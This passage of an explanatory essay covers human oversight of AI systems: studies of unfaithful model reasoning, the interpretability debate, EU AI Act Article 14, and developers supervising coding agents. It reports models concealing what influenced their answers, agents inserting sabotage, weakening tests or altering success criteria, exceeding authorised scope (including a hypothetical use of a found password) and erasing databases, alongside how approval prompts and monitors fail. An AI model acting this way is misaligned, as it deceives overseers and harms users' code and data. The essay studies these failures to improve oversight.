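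Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested this on a larger scale in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint.

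*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) used a different test on 16 models, removing one step of the reasoning at a time and checking whether the answer changed. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. In o4-mini, which OpenAI trained specifically to reason, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of the six tasks. However, a step can be unnecessary without being false. A person can give three good reasons for thinking a film review is favourable and still reach that conclusion from any two of them.

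Reasoning can also mislead by looking responsible. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined a task in which models had to stay faithful to a source text. When the source conflicted with the model's training, a Claude model most often reasoned that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o usually departed from the source without mentioning it. Claude's reasoning at least showed why it had done so, but a reader who did not know about the instruction to stay faithful would have seen only sensible caution. DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful in 81.3% of cases, so the problem varies considerably between models.

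Readers are not very good at finding flaws in a model's reasoning, even when the reasoning is written out for them. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read reasoning that contained errors. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, and those who agreed and had more trust detected fewer errors.

Written reasoning can still be useful, because a reader can check whether an argument is sound without knowing whether it caused the answer, as people apparently did with some of ChatGPT-5's LSAT explanations. A mathematical proof, for example, is valid or invalid regardless of how its author thought of it. But the reasoning is a poor basis for predicting what the model will do next time, because the professor's remark may determine the next answer too.

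### Readable models or tested ones

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that important decisions should not depend on explanations of black boxes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she points out that an explanation cannot match a black box completely, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead. An explanation that matches the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person affected by the decision cannot know whether theirs is one of those cases.

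Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial program whose workings are secret, to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. She describes a list of three short rules, based only on age, sex and previous offences, that was about as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone can check whether the rules are fair and whether a clerk has entered the number of offences correctly. With a secret formula, a typing error could affect a prison sentence without anyone noticing.

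Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued the opposite in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience showed that it worked. Many other treatments had a convincing mechanism but turned out to be useless or harmful. London concluded that carefully testing whether a system is accurate for its intended use is worth more than explaining how it works.

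Test results have the same limits as the dairy's records. A developer can replace a language model overnight, whereas aspirin stays the same, and a hospital may use a model on patients unlike those in the test. Readable models offer some protection, because an expert can look for bad rules before they cause harm. The apartment experiments suggest that this expert should not be the person who uses the model for ordinary decisions, because that person may do worse when the formula is visible.

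Rudin's argument is strongest when the input is a table of meaningful facts, as with criminal records or loan applications. If a three-rule list performs as well as a secret program, there is little reason to accept the secrecy. For work such as summarising a medical history, no fully readable system performs nearly as well as a large language model, so anyone who wants that help has to rely on tests, on checking the output, or on both.

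### What European law asks an overseer to understand

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including AI that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and the organisation using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

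Article 14 requires that these overseers be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools available for doing so;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
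- stop it safely.

Most of this is knowledge of how the system behaves. A recruiter would need to know, for instance, that a screening system performs badly on applicants with career breaks, but not which weights are responsible. Interpreting the output might take some knowledge of how the system works, but the article does not require a full account of the mechanism, which nobody could give for a large neural network.

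The duty to remain aware of automation bias looks weaker than the rest. A recruiter can know about the bias and still not know which recommendation is wrong. The experiments suggest more practical measures, such as recording a judgement before seeing the AI's, flagging unusual cases, and making corrections as easy as approvals. Recruiters also need time to use these measures. A recruiter who has to process 300 applications in a day has little opportunity to overrule the system, even with the authority to do so.

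These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed the high-risk duties, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

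## Developers supervising coding agents

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading a program's files, changing them, running commands and seeing the results. If a developer asks it to fix a bug, it looks for the cause, edits the code, runs the program's tests, and edits again if one fails. A doctor can reject a language model's bad advice before it affects a patient, but a coding agent acts on its own conclusions. Because the agent closes the control loop itself, the developer is exercising supervisory control in Sheridan's strict sense.

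### From five functions to seven stages

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, started from Sheridan's five functions to study how developers supervise coding agents. They watched 19 experienced developers each spend about 40 minutes on a task from their own projects, such as fixing order bugs in a trading system or adding sound effects to a game. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they supervised the agent. The researchers combined their observations with the diagrams into a scheme of seven stages, which they then used to analyse 102 Reddit threads containing 12,912 comments.

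| Sheridan's function | Stages in the new scheme | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Plan | The written plan usually serves as the first instruction too |
| Instructing | Plan and Teach | Teach now means only telling the agent what to correct |
| Monitoring | Monitor, Wait and Review | Developers often look away while the agent works, and judge the finished result separately |
| Intervening | Teach and Manual Fix | The developer either redirects the agent or makes the correction personally |
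| Learning | Update Assets | Developers write lessons into files that the agent reads |

SUPERMAN's operator had to decide to remove a nut and then express that decision in 14 commands. A coding agent accepts a plan in ordinary language, and one participant remarked that "the planning itself was the teaching". Developers still put a lot of work into the plan. They often revise it several times, and may ask the agent or a second AI to criticise it, before they let the agent change any code.

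Participants distinguished waiting from monitoring. An agent can work alone long enough for the developer to plan another task, supervise a second agent or, as one participant admitted, watch YouTube. Sheridan's 1970 calculation was about how long to wait between readings, so treating waiting as a separate stage departs less from his model than it might seem to.

Review is a bigger change. A pasteurisation plant keeps running, so the operator uses each reading to make the next adjustment. A coding agent finishes its task, and the developer then has to compare the resulting changes with what they wanted. In the first 30 threads that Park and colleagues analysed, 366 of the 1,114 relevant excerpts concerned review and 73 concerned monitoring. These figures measure what developers write about, which may differ from how they spend their time.

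In Sheridan's model, the supervisor learns from experience and remembers the lessons. Developers now also write them in an instruction file for the agent to read in later sessions. One developer kept a file of every mistake the agent made and told the agent to add to it. The lessons are then still available if the developer forgets them or a colleague takes over. As with SUPERMAN's ADAPT command, though, someone who doesn't know about a change may not understand why the machine behaves differently from before.

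Park and colleagues showed participants Sheridan's framework before they drew their diagrams. Participants were told not to feel bound by it, but it may still have influenced how they divided up their work. The researchers also chose the Reddit threads with the most discussion of supervision, so developers who supervise carelessly and never write about it are probably missing from the sample. They did not measure results, so their scheme describes what developers do but not which practices work.

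### One task through the loops

Suppose a developer at an online shop wants to let customers cancel their orders. She writes a plan that describes the situation, what counts as success, and what the agent must not change. The agent asks what should happen to orders that have already left the warehouse. She hadn't thought of that, so she revises the plan.

After the agent starts work, the developer reads its messages for a few minutes and then begins planning another task. She doesn't see the agent rewriting the payment system. If she had, she would have stopped it and gone back to the plan for its task.

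When the agent finishes, all the tests pass. The developer cancels a trial order herself and finds that the customer gets a refund but the shop's stock count doesn't go up. She tells the agent, which resumes work, and then she reviews the whole result again, including the parts she had already checked, since the agent may have changed them too. The cancel button has an odd label, so she rewrites it herself and checks the page once more. Finally, she adds a rule to the instruction file requiring any change to an order's status to update the stock too, and her next plan starts from that file.

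Because every test had passed, the developer would have accepted the work if she hadn't known that cancelled goods go back on the shelf. She didn't need to know how the model's weights produced the code.

### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at first asked users by default to approve each action, such as running a command. Users could instead let it approve its own actions and interrupt it if something looked wrong. On the ten-level scale, switching to this second approach is roughly a move from level 5 to level 6, except that the agent doesn't pause to allow a veto. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how new and experienced users supervised Claude Code. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.

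| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic suggests that experienced users still supervise the agent but do it differently, letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the settings explain part of the pattern, because someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one and so has less reason to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to be those the agent suits best. The figures don't show how many mistakes either group missed.

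The most common reason for interrupting the agent, in 32% of cases, was to correct it or supply missing technical information. The agent also stopped by itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These stops help if the model can detect its own uncertainty, but they don't protect against errors it makes with confidence.

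Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. People had some involvement in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step is less practical on a complex task because it has more steps, but mistakes may also be harder to find. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see whether people checked the work later.

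Approving each action gives less protection than it appears to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. The high approval rate could be sensible if nearly all the commands were safe, so Anthropic had a research firm test 1,053 paid professionals by replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

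Anthropic was arguing for replacing these approvals with an automatic check. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and developers may be more careful with their own files. Still, low stakes don't easily explain why the testers got worse as the session went on, since the stakes stayed the same.

In the dairy calculation, a test caught 80% of bad batches no matter how many the operator had already tested. A person clicking "approve" is less consistent, and each extra request may make them review the others less carefully. A developer who reviews only five consequential actions may therefore prevent more harm than one who reviews the same five among two hundred routine ones.

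### Shortcuts in review

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews revealed four forms of oversight:

- setting limits before giving the agent a task, for example by listing files it must never delete;
- planning the work together with the agent;
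- monitoring it as it works;
- reviewing the result.

Developers rarely monitored agents as they worked, and most never chose to look at an agent's reasoning. They usually gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. They also had grounds to doubt the reasoning. One developer estimated that the agent gave the wrong reason for its actions 10% of the time, and that it sounded just as confident when it did. Correcting an agent's mistakes partway through a task often failed, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

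Most of the checking therefore came at the end, when developers had to read code they hadn't written. One compared this to reading somebody else's handwriting. Another spent a long time working out where to make a change as small as a font size. After each correction by the agent, developers had to review the code again. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts developers used to cope, each of which can fail.

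| Shortcut | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Treating the agent's plan as a record of what it did | The agent departed from the plan |
| Treating passed tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests miss an important case, or the agent wrote them to fit its own mistake |
| Skimming the code and the agent's summary | The error is small, or the summary omits it |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer can't recognise a mistake |

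Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because developers cannot follow everything an agent does. This defence is reasonable for the first three, if the developer knows when each one fails. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is harder to defend, because it removes the check where the developer is weakest. One participant released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month before. They had read every line, and it all looked right. Another gave two agents the same request and trusted the answer more if the agents agreed, which helps only if they don't make the same mistakes.

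*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of over 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that an agent had inserted sabotage into their code. Even when a monitoring system explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the sabotage. Sabotage is harder to spot than an ordinary mistake because it may come with a plausible cover story, but the most common failure was barely reviewing the code.

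Long and colleagues built a dashboard for developers who run several agents at once, showing what each agent was doing and which one needed attention. Sixteen developers completed short tasks 63% faster with it and supervised one more agent at their busiest. However, they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents, and they still had to look at the code to judge the agents' work.

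### Losing track of the program

Sheridan expected a supervisor to picture the process that a computer was controlling. For a developer, the process is the program being written, and the computer is the agent. Experienced developers seem to distinguish between the two as he did. On Reddit, they wrote about keeping a mental model of how their code worked, and one read the code after each run to "stay in control".

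Supervising a coding agent is difficult because the agent keeps rewriting the process being supervised, which is the program. A pilot's knowledge of aerodynamics stays correct however long the autopilot flies, but a developer who knew a program thoroughly in January may recognise only half of it in June if an agent has written the rest. SUPERMAN's operator could at least see the nut, so a developer who examines neither the agent nor the program is in a worse position.

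Using AI may also make it harder to learn the skills needed for review. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 mostly junior developers complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, that group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The biggest difference was on questions about finding and fixing errors, which is much of what a reviewer does. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

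People who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to do better on the quiz than those who had it do all the work. They chose their own approach, so they may have learned more because they were more curious. The assistant only answered questions in a chat. An agent does much more of the work itself, so developers who use one could learn even less. They took the quiz right after the task, so the effect over years is unknown. But the result is what one would expect from Bainbridge's argument for people who start their careers as supervisors.

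### Perceived and measured speed

Developers also have to judge whether using AI saves time at all. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced developers worked on projects they knew well and were allowed to use AI only on randomly selected tasks.

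Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and newer, better agents. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (plausible range 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time (plausible range 15% less to 9% more).

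METR doesn't trust these estimates and thinks the real saving is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants did not submit some of the tasks they least wanted to do without AI. One participant did not finish any of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Others ran several agents at once and had trouble saying how long each task took.

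In a survey METR published later (2026), the median respondent who used AI tools reported working three times as fast with them. That would cut the time a task takes by 67%, far more than either experiment found. Some of the difference may be real, because the survey covered different people, who by then had better tools. METR's own staff reported the smallest increase in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

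The first trial showed that experienced professionals can be wrong about whether a machine speeds them up or slows them down. Developers may delegate the wrong tasks for months without noticing if they base their trust in the agent and their confidence in themselves, the two quantities in John Lee's model, on such impressions. They could check their impressions by timing a few randomly chosen tasks with and without the agent, much as the dairy operator tested batches at random. The trial did not measure how well developers judge the quality of code.

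### Where agents differ from Sheridan's machines

An agent is not much like the employee in Sheridan's comparison with management. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out that employees learn what their organisation cares about from training and conversation. A manager can ask employees whether they understand why something matters. An agent lacks that background, and talking to it doesn't guarantee that it will behave differently.

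SUPERMAN didn't share its operator's values either, but it could only carry out its stored commands, whereas a coding agent chooses how to do a task. If a developer asks it to make a failing test pass, it might repair the program or weaken the test, and both would satisfy the request as worded. Developers on Reddit described agents that changed the success criteria as they worked, or did more than the plan called for. One considered any unplanned addition a problem "even if the extra thing looks reasonable on its own".

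Instructions in plain language also leave gaps that a list of commands would not. One of Dhanorkar's participants gave the example of a program that plans a journey with a break at a certain town. An agent may only add the town to the route, whereas an experienced programmer would realise that the program also needs the length of the break. The developer may not notice the gap until the review, because the missing detail seemed too obvious to mention.

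The same request can also lead to different results. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and an agent's output at one step becomes its input for the next, so small differences can grow. Suppose a task has 50 steps and each independently has a 99% chance of going right; the chance that all 50 go right is about 60%. A successful run is therefore weak evidence that the next one will succeed, even with the same request.

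Agents also change over time. A developer who has spent months learning an agent's habits may find that its maker has replaced the underlying model. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) observes that an agent with a memory can differ from one week to the next even if nobody has announced a change, and suggests defining when test evidence expires. Developers also change the agent themselves whenever they add a rule to its instruction file, and a rule that prevents one mistake may cause another.

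It can also be harder to tell whether code is correct. Baum and colleagues note that Sheridan's framework suited physical systems with a clear right answer. For example, a nut is either on the bolt or not. Code can do what the developer asked and still be repetitive, hard to maintain or insecure, and some of these faults may not matter until someone tries to change the program a year later.

Baum and colleagues think these differences change when supervision should happen. Their example is an agent that handles a researcher's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she approves every message, she gains little from the agent. If she only reviews its overall record occasionally, she may discover too late that it has been turning away students. They propose that she set out rules, values and conditions for consulting her in advance, inspect the results afterwards, and revise the rules. Her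 supervision would then involve more planning, instructing and learning, and less continuous monitoring.

Many developers already work this way, giving agents limits, detailed plans and instruction files. But the proposal depends on the agent following the rules and recognising when to ask, and on the researcher's foresight. She might forbid the agent to send unpublished results to journalists but not think of a journalist who poses as a student. She can add a rule after the first mistake, which is reasonable if the agent scheduled a meeting badly but too late if the results are already public. Baum and colleagues acknowledge the risk of an illusion of control. Their argument is philosophical, and experiments would be needed to show how often such rules work.

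### Staying within authorised limits

A developer who trusts an agent's purpose, in Lee and See's sense, believes that its makers designed it for this kind of work and that it will pursue the user's goal within the limits the user has set.

OpenAI found in internal tests that its GPT-6.1 Astra model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The company shelved the public release planned for October 2026, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A model can be very good at its tasks and still have this fault, so an agent's success rate does not show whether it will leave a file alone when told to.

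Developers might never discover such a fault in ordinary use. If an agent fixed a bug by using a password it had found in another folder, the program would work and pass its tests, and only someone who read the log would know. Users therefore depend on the maker to test the agent, much as pilots depend on an aircraft's engineers. OpenAI's tests could reveal the behaviour without explaining what caused it, and that was enough to justify withholding the model. Predicting which new situations would lead the model to exceed its authority is harder, and would take either many more tests or a better understanding of how it works.

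### Tests, small steps and enforced limits

Even if developers can't predict an agent's mistakes, they can make them easier to find and undo, most obviously with tests. One developer on Reddit defined "done" before the agent started as a certain test passing and nothing outside a certain file changing. Another had the most relevant test run after every edit, so that the agent saw a failure "before it stacks three more edits on a broken base".

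One of Dhanorkar's participants went further, saying that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured exactly what the designers wanted. Knowing how the program works would then be as unnecessary as knowing how the agent works. But this condition is very hard to meet, because a test checks only what someone thought to test. For example, the online shop's order cancellation passed every test but left the stock count wrong.

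When tasks are small, the agent has to guess less and the developer has less to read, both in the first review and when reviewing everything again after a correction. But the developer has to spend more time dividing up the work, and pieces that are correct separately may still not fit together.

In the dairy calculation, reversible changes reduce $L$, the loss from an error that nobody catches in time. Developers usually keep earlier versions of their code, so they can undo a bad edit in seconds. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public service as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but a few of these can do great damage. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention a coding agent from Replit that erased databases. It is safer to let an agent work on a copy of the data, where a deletion is only a nuisance.

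Limits on what the agent may do are more dependable if software enforces them. A developer on Reddit complained that an agent could read written guidance and still stop following it as the conversation grew longer. The developer preferred hooks, small programs that run automatically at fixed points, such as after every edit. An agent without access to the customer database can't delete it, however the agent interprets a request. Such a limit works even if the developer is wrong to trust the agent's purpose, although someone has to anticipate the danger.

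Some developers also have agents from different companies review each other's work, hoping that the agents will miss different mistakes. Others put more effort into the plan and say the agent then needs fewer corrections. Most of these reports come from people who like the methods they describe. Park and colleagues call for experiments on whether more planning reduces later corrections and whether review by agents improves code.

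How closely developers read the code often depends on how serious a mistake would be. One of Dhanorkar's participants let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. Another read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because decisions colleagues made in meetings depended on this participant knowing exactly how it worked.
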